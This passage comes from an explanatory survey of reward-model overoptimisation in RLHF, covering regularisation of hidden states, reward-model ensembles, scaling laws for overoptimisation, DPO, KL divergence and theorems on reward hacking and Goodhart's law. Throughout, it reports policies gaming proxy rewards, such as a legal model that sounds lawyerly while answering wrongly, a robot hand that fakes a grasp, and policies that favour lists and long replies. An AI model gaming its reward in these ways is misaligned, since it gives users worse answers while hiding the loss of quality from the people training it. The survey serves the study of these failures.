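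The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers generated the reasons from the simulator's own reward, by working out which components favoured the winning attempt, instead of collecting them from people. Human labelers may give vague reasons, or reasons they thought of after choosing. The method also hasn't been shown to work on reward models for text, where "because it is correct" may be much harder to represent as a single direction than "because the cube is larger".

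*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates new situations into familiar ones. A robot trained on demonstrations of people keeping coffee away from a laptop might learn to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from electronics. GIFT uses a language model to infer the intent by comparing preferred behaviour with other behaviour, and then to match each new object to one from training that plays the same role. If the intent is to pack art supplies, it treats modelling clay like a paintbrush from training. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names. The method relies on the language model inferring the right intent, which may be difficult when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

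### Do widely spread hidden states cause the failure?

Hong and colleagues propose a cause inside the reward model. Just before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a long vector h, called the hidden state. A final layer with weights W turns this into a number, so

r = |W| · |h| · cos ψ,

where ψ is here the angle between W and h. In their experiments |W| stayed close to 1 throughout training. The loss keeps rewarding larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses, so the hidden states have to supply them, and the distance between the two hidden states did grow during training. Hong and colleagues argue that the lengths |h| become too widely dispersed as a result, and that this is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar text.

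Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

If a batch contains two pairs, one scored 3 and 1 and the other 2 and −2, the average score is 1 and the penalty is λ. The dispersion of |h| was much smaller after training with this penalty, but it is not obvious why, since scores of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty. According to the paper, the penalty pushes back on each response in proportion to its own score, but differentiating the formula shows that it pushes every response in the batch equally.

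To test the explanation, the researchers compared several losses that should affect the dispersion differently. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters. The last column gives the rank correlation with the gold model when both the prompts and the models generating the responses were new.

| Loss | Accuracy on familiar prompts and writers | Rank correlation, both new |
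|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 81.3% | 0.507 |
| Extra reward for large scores | 80.3% | 0.494 |
| No reward for gaps beyond a limit | 81.1% | 0.513 |
| Scores divided by their overall size | 77.9% | 0.449 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 81.3% | 0.521 |

The first three rows fit the explanation, since encouraging large scores hurt and limiting the gap helped slightly. Dividing by the size of the scores did worst, though it should have helped too. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of h carries useful information and should be restrained rather than removed. The loss that divides by size may instead have done worst for a reason unrelated to dispersion. It caps the gap at √2, so the model can never be more than about 80% confident.

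The experiments support the penalty better than they support the causal claim, because each loss changes many things about the model at once and no comparison varies only the dispersion. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) starts from much the same mathematics and gives a different explanation, though both could be true. The size of a training update depends on the distance between the two hidden states as well as on the prediction error. Pairs with subtle differences have similar hidden states, so the model gets only a weak update from the cases it most needs to learn.

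The penalty's benefits are also mixed. On RM-Bench, a public test that includes pairs with subtle differences, the strongest setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Hong and colleagues defend this tradeoff by citing earlier evidence that accuracy on hard pairs better predicts how a trained policy will perform.

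They then trained a small policy against a standard reward model and against one with a weaker penalty. Responses averaged 2,180 units in length with the standard model and 1,337 with the penalised one, so the penalty seems to have reduced the bias towards length. The length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. The paper's abstract describes this rise of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase, which is correct in relative terms.

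Other methods constrain the reward model's hidden states directly. Developers can keep them close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. They can also keep training the reward model to generate text, as *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) proposes.

### Using disagreement between reward models

If equally accurate reward models differ on new inputs, their disagreement can serve as a warning. An ensemble scores each response with several models and combines the scores. The simplest rule takes the average. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement. The three models in the first table of this section give a long, correct answer scores of 2, 2 and 2, and a long, wrong one scores of 0, 1 and 2. All three rules favour the correct answer, on which the models agree.

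In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules completely prevented overoptimisation, but averaging did not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. All the experiments used a gold reward model in place of human judgement.

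Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models, either from five different pretraining runs or from a single one. They selected Reddit summaries by best-of-n sampling, and a larger reward model compared them with summaries from the untuned policy. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 90% for ensembles from five. However, policies trained on the more diverse ensembles still produced the lists and double-length summaries described above. All five models in an ensemble gave these features higher scores, so averaging the scores did not remove the preference.

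To explain why the members agreed about text so unlike their training data, Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work showing that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but express too little far from the training data. Training moves a policy towards responses that all the members score highly, and on those responses the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the example of long and correct answers, five models for which length was twice as prominent as correctness would all give the long, wrong answer the higher score.

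Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance U. For an ensemble of J models,

variance of the average error = S + U/J, and expected disagreement = U(J − 1)/J.

Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the error specific to each model (variance U), not the error they share (variance S). With five models and S = U = 0.5, the ensemble's error variance is 0.6 and the disagreement between models is 0.4. With S = 0.9 and U = 0.1, the error variance rises to 0.92 but the disagreement drops to 0.08, so the less accurate ensemble looks more trustworthy.

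In a test on real models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the evaluators' errors, and even an unlimited number of equally correlated evaluators would be worth only about 1.8. The four evaluators could be worth more than 1.5, however, because they were compared with another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all the evaluators.

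They also had five evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. At least one of the 32 was correct for about 37% of the problems. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and the best single evaluator did so for 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The ensemble beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate rules, including the cautious ones, clearly beat the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the results may differ with a stronger model.

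A full ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, including several output layers on one shared model, small add-on modules, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Variants that start from a single pretrained model save compute by sharing that model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that the pretrained model was the most useful part to vary.

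If all the models in an ensemble share an error, no way of combining their scores can reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If every model adds one point to replies that contain a list, the scores are identical to those of unbiased models judging replies that really are one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a verified answer or new human labels on pairs where the reply without a list is better.

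## How far can a policy be optimised before true quality falls?

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually improves its responses at first and then makes them worse. The point at which quality starts to fall depends on the reward model, how much preference data it was trained on and the optimisation method.

Stiennon and colleagues measured this pattern in 2020 using human judgements. They trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. The team also used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, an older metric that counts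 the words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with a reward model.

### Why optimisation selects for errors

A reward model's score can be treated as the true reward plus an error. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest score favours both. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 keeps a reply that typically scores in the top 0.1% of what the policy writes, and reinforcement learning can produce replies that the policy would almost never have written at the start. The training comparisons contain few such replies, so optimisation itself causes a distribution shift towards replies that the reward model overrates.

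These errors don't have to make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the error is independent of the true reward and both follow a normal distribution. On average,

gain in true reward = gain in score × V/(V + E),

where V is the variance of the true reward and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, a reply that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average. That is disappointing, but more optimisation still helps. For quality to fall, the errors must have a different distribution, for example with occasional very large values, or a pattern in the training data, such as a link between length and quality, must break down outside it. Gao and colleagues expect that such breakdowns caused most of the fall in their experiments.

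An error that is the same for every reply doesn't change which one best-of-n sampling picks, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The paper also lists four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derived: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Which of these happens depends on which replies the errors favour.

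### A larger reward model in place of people

Tracing these curves in detail requires ratings for many policies at many stages of optimisation, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They generated 100,000 pairs of replies from a policy, labelled the reply with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and used these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the true reward. Most later studies copied this design. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to reflect that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully.

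In one of the paper's examples, a small proxy chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, it chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose a reply about a tornado. The proxy score almost quadrupled, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

### The two curves

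Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. If R is the gain in gold reward, then

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the fall start earlier.

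For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the share of the policy's replies that score below a given reply. Best-of-n sampling makes that reply n·u^(n−1) times as probable as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected replies gives the formula. This derivation assumes that no two replies tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy has ten equally likely replies, selection can move it by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

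The following table is an illustration, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 chosen for convenience.

| Replies drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 replies. Ten replies give 83% of the maximum gain with a fifteenth of the sampling. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so going moderately past it loses little quality. The gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million replies.

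Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve still fitted well.

The peak is harder to predict from the reinforcement learning formula, which puts it at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Halving β moves it to 403 nats, while the same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 1 nat to 4. A small error in the fitted constants could therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one. The formula's slope is also infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold there.

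### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models before true quality fell. With training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, β, the coefficient for the later losses, fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, α, the coefficient for the initial gain, was nearly the same for every size, so a larger reward model mainly reduced the later losses.

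More data helped too, although Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as much training as four passes over 2,000, gave a loss of 0.655.

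Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better replies than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

The KL penalty result is more surprising, since developers use the penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation. The penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

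Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a run into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final reward. This formula implies that extra rounds always help, but Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. A later gold-model study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

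### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but quality can still rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation policies with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use other loss functions. They tried seven strengths of KL constraint and three model sizes between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

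Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Under loose constraints, most policies performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. Model size may matter more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the policy also contains the implicit reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model.

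The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, and that curve is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula describes this pattern.

True quality can fall even though these methods train on a fixed set of pairs and never score new replies. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to underspecification. Suppose a policy starts with three equally likely replies, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for the three replies give the same loss as 1%, 1% and 98%. Training can therefore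 shift probability to C, even though C appears in no comparison. In a small simulated task, all three methods did move probability to sequences missing from the data.

### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the formula for data that was missing from the 2022 work. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

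√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. While K is smaller, the policy can't use everything in the data. Once K exceeds log M, the data has no more information for further optimisation to use.

The theory treats alignment as choosing from a large collection of responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. Someone fixes the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy also has no information about the rewards. Under these assumptions, no policy can do better than

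gain ≤ s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can improve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of these are relevant to the prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can at best choose the top one of these 2pM. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, that response is about s√(2 log(2pM)) better than average.

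The divergence K limits the gain even with unlimited data. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence.

A simple procedure comes close to the ceiling by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes no more than M comparisons. If the labels contain no noise, this ranks all the responses, and the policy can choose the best relevant one. The ranking covers about √M responses instead of M, so the logarithm is about half as large and, for large M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove the same kind of growth for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

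By this law, extra data has quickly diminishing returns. When data is the limiting factor, raising the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, pM, from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the gain by 4.9%, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 increases it by 3.0%. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 relevant comparisons would take a trillion relevant comparisons. The divergence budget that matches the data, K ≈ log(pM), grows by only 0.69 nats each time pM doubles. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so doubling pM justifies drawing about twice as many replies.

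To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy. In some runs, they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The table shows the share (R²) of the variation in peak reward explained by four formulas, each with a fitted slope and intercept.

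| Proxy size and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results are strong evidence that the gain grows far more slowly than M or √M. They are much weaker evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M, because a plot of one against the other is almost straight over this range of M, departing from a line by at most about 4% of the total rise. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. Replacing best-of-n sampling with an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled replies by their scores, gave similar fits.

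The experiment also tests only part of the law. It records the peak over all values of n, which shows how the gain depends on data but doesn't test the rule that the smaller of log M and K sets the limit. The researchers always collected 300 comparisons per prompt, so a developer can't use their results to decide whether to add prompts or collect more comparisons for each.

The theory's assumptions are also quite unrealistic. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. It also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed. The distributions that Aouad and colleagues examined weren't normal, although the formula still fitted well.

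A more important limitation is that the law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so the expected true reward always equals the expected score. Extra optimisation therefore can't do harm, and the gain levels off. Trained reward models have no such guarantee. The budget K ≈ log(pM) indicates where the information in the data runs out, but the theorem doesn't predict how much quality a policy loses by going further. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

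### Is a gold model a fair substitute for people?

As a policy is optimised, true quality probably rises and then falls even when the grader isn't another reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern with human labelers, and Rafailov and colleagues found it with GPT-4 as the judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy under best-of-n sampling also rises and then falls as n grows on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because these problems have known answers, that result can't be an artefact of using one reward model to grade another.

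The exact location of the peak is less trustworthy. The gold model and its proxy are both reward models, and Gao and colleagues note that errors common to such models might prevent their results from carrying over to people. If both models overrate long replies, the gold score will keep rising after people start to find the replies too long, and the measured peak will come too late.

The gold model can also be plainly wrong. In the riddle about holes and water, the proxy eventually picked a reply about potholes from 30,000 candidates. The gold model scored that reply 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

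Gao and colleagues think the main limitation of their design is that it can't detect errors in the labels themselves. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would score the fake grasp as a success.

Few studies check true quality directly with people, because human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect throughout a training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives this as the reason nearly all earlier studies used gold models, and used GPT-4o to imitate people in one of its own experiments.

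Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, found a cheaper way to use human judgement. They took existing collections of texts that several people had rated, gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores, and calculated how much the average human rating rose. For small divergences, they show mathematically that

gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL,

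which is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. With GPT-4o's scores of summaries as the proxy, the average human rating rose by 0.068 at a divergence of 0.10 nats, and the prediction was off by 0.012 on average. Leaving out the B term raised the error to 0.017.

This result uses real human ratings and supports the start of the curve, but 0.10 nats is a very small distance. Choosing the better of two replies moves a policy by about 0.19 nats. The method also reweights existing texts rather than generating new ones, so it can't show where human ratings would peak during training.

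### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing optimisation methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the replies and to overoptimise them. Comparing the two at the same divergence, such as 10 nats, could make reinforcement learning look safer only because it had optimised less. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

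KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities of replies, whether or not it affects their quality. A policy that switches from British to American spelling may move a long way without getting better or worse. A policy that used to answer yes or no at random and now always answers yes has moved by only 0.69 nats, even if half its answers are now wrong in a new and systematic way.

Methods also differ in how much they raise the score for a given divergence. According to *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), best-of-n sampling comes close to the best possible trade-off between the two, under simplifying assumptions. This suggests that much of the extra divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't raise the score. DPO was similarly inefficient in an experiment by Choi and colleagues. It gained 0.021 on a second reward model that wasn't used in training,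 while reweighting the same candidate replies directly by their proxy scores gained 0.042 at the same divergence.

The divergence is also hard to measure. For a trained policy, developers have to estimate it from a limited sample of replies, and training that penalises the estimate can exploit its errors. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found large differences in reply length that the estimated divergence didn't reflect.

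True quality can fall even when the reported KL divergence is very small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that learned to sound more like a lawyer while getting more answers wrong. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged divergence stayed below 0.01. These two accuracy figures are imprecise because the test had only 84 questions. On a larger set of 320, accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points by the end of training. The logged divergence may be an average per token, as is common in training software. If so, 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, and a developer who took 0.007 as the figure for the whole answer would greatly underestimate how far the policy had moved.

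## Can low error on training data guarantee a good policy?

Low training error alone guarantees very little, because the average error gives little weight to responses that are rare in the training data, and an optimised policy may produce almost nothing else. Theorems that guarantee a good policy need further assumptions about which responses the data cover, how large the errors on rare responses are, or how far optimisation moves the policy. Many of these theorems are about regret, the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best available one.

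### A small average error and a large regret

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one. That response makes up one in a million of the training responses, and its score is 1,000 points too high. The average error is only 0.001 points. But if the correct scores differ by only a few points, a policy that always picks the highest score will produce only the overrated response. If that response is worthless, the regret is as large as possible.

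More generally, if the average absolute error is ε and a response has probability p in the training data, the error on that response can be as large as ε/p. A guarantee is possible if every response has probability at least p:

regret of always picking the highest score ≤ ε/p.

The policy picks the wrong response only if the reward model overrates that response, underrates the best one, or both. The two errors must add up to at least the regret, and each counts towards ε with a weight of at least p. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 points requires an average error below 0.0000001. Many ordinary replies from a language model are far less probable than one in a million, so the bound is of little practical use for language models.

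Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't necessarily help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies rewards fitted by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The estimated reward converges to the true one under an error measure that depends on the data. But the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can still fail, because the data hardly cover some of the responses it can choose.

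The paper's remedy is pessimism, or choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward still consistent with the data. Suppose the data put one reply's reward at 1.0 ± 0.02 and another's at 1.5 ± 2. The second reply has the higher estimate, but a pessimistic policy compares the lower bounds, 0.98 and −0.5, and picks the first. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same principle for the same reason. Pessimism still needs data that cover a good policy. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the regret bounds contain a coverage coefficient and become vacuous when it is infinite.

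The 2023 paper suggests that developers can get this pessimism by penalising the policy during training, as the InstructGPT team did with its KL penalty. Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on the reward model's largest errors.

### Why harmless proxies are so rare

A developer might settle for a proxy that is inaccurate but harmless, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. The paper's main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It shows that a proxy that is unhackable over all policies must rank them exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

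The reason is that a policy can mix responses. Suppose an assistant has three possible replies to a question.

| Reply | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 1 |
| Partial answer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

The proxy orders every pair correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a policy that gives the full answer 45% of the time and no answer otherwise averages 0.45 on both the proxy and the true reward. Switching to a policy that always gives the partial answer raises the proxy to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0.3. If the proxy gives the partial answer any score other than 0.3, it will misrank some mixture of full answers and no answers against the partial answer. To rank all such policies correctly, the proxy must get the gaps between scores exactly right as well as their order.

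The problem remains even if we ignore bad policies. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed margin of the highest, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The proof requires only that a set allow small changes of probability in every direction, and both sets do.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean or not clean each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. But training a language model changes probabilities continuously, so the finite case offers developers little reassurance.

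The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the table, a policy that maximises the proxy always gives the full answer, which is also the best reply. The proxy counts as hackable only because training could pass through a worse policy before reaching that one. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often optimisation will do harm.

### The geometry of the turning point

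*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why true reward often rises before it falls. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The explanation applies to any task with finitely many states and actions, but one prompt with three replies is enough to show it.

Suppose replies A, B and C have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and true rewards of 2, 3 and 0. The policy starts by giving each reply a third of the time. Training then changes these probabilities in the direction that raises the average proxy score fastest.

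| Stage | A | B | C | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C reaches zero | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

At first, training mostly replaces C, the worst reply on both measures. Once C's probability reaches zero, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace B with A, which lowers the true reward. The true reward stops rising and starts to fall when the policy reaches a limit, in this case that a probability can't be negative.

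For longer tasks, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the occupancy measure in a straight line until it meets a face, then turns to follow that face. Each turn may lead in a direction that lowers the true reward.

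This picture leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is currently moving. If φ + θ exceeds 90°, some true reward within the allowed angle is falling, so training should stop when

cos φ < sin θ.

In the example, θ is about 38°. The policy first moves straight along the proxy, so φ is zero. After C disappears, φ is about 71° and θ + φ is 109°. The rule stops training at 60% A and 40% B, exactly where the true reward peaks. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when training follows the steepest path, φ never shrinks. Along that path, the rule's stopping point gives the best worst-case true reward.

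The experiments used small simulated worlds such as grids, random environments and trees, and varied their size, the reward functions and the strength of optimisation. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it protects against the worst possible true reward within the angle, which is usually not the actual one. If the true reward in the example had been identical to the proxy, stopping at 60% would have given 2.6 instead of 3.

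The rule is also hard to apply to a language model. Someone has to supply θ, and if it is too small, the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule. Even in the small worlds, the researchers had to approximate the steepest path because computing it exactly takes too long.

### Rare, extreme errors and the KL penalty

Developers mostly rely on a KL penalty instead of a stopping rule. Return to the overrated response, with a probability of one in a million and a score 1,000 points too high, and suppose a policy gives it 1% of the time. The average proxy score rises by about 10 points. The divergence is

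KL = 0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

That divergence is less than half of what choosing the better of two replies produces, so by this measure the new policy has hardly changed. It also behaves like the old one 99% of the time, and its true quality is about the same or slightly worse.

A stronger penalty can suppress the overrated reply, but the policy then learns almost nothing from ordinary differences in quality. Under a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and rescales. Keeping the overrated reply below 1% requires β of about 109. At that setting, a two-point lead in score raises one reply's probability relative to another's by only 2%.

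*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In the table, a reply with an error of x starts with probability 1/x², and the policy raises that probability to 10/x.

| Error of the reply (x) | Starting probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
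|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.00002 |

The proof works because a policy can get the same gain in average score from rarer outputs with larger errors, and the KL divergence this takes shrinks towards zero. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that close to the start can't have a noticeably higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, a high proxy score with almost no gain in true reward, catastrophic Goodhart. When the error is light-tailed, the KL divergence doesn't shrink towards zero. If an error of x has probability e^(−x), raising the average score by 10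 takes 9.7 nats using outputs with an error of 100 and 9.9 nats using outputs with an error of 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one plot was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1% of the time would diverge from the original policy by 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find sequences with higher scores, and both reward models are from 2024 or earlier.

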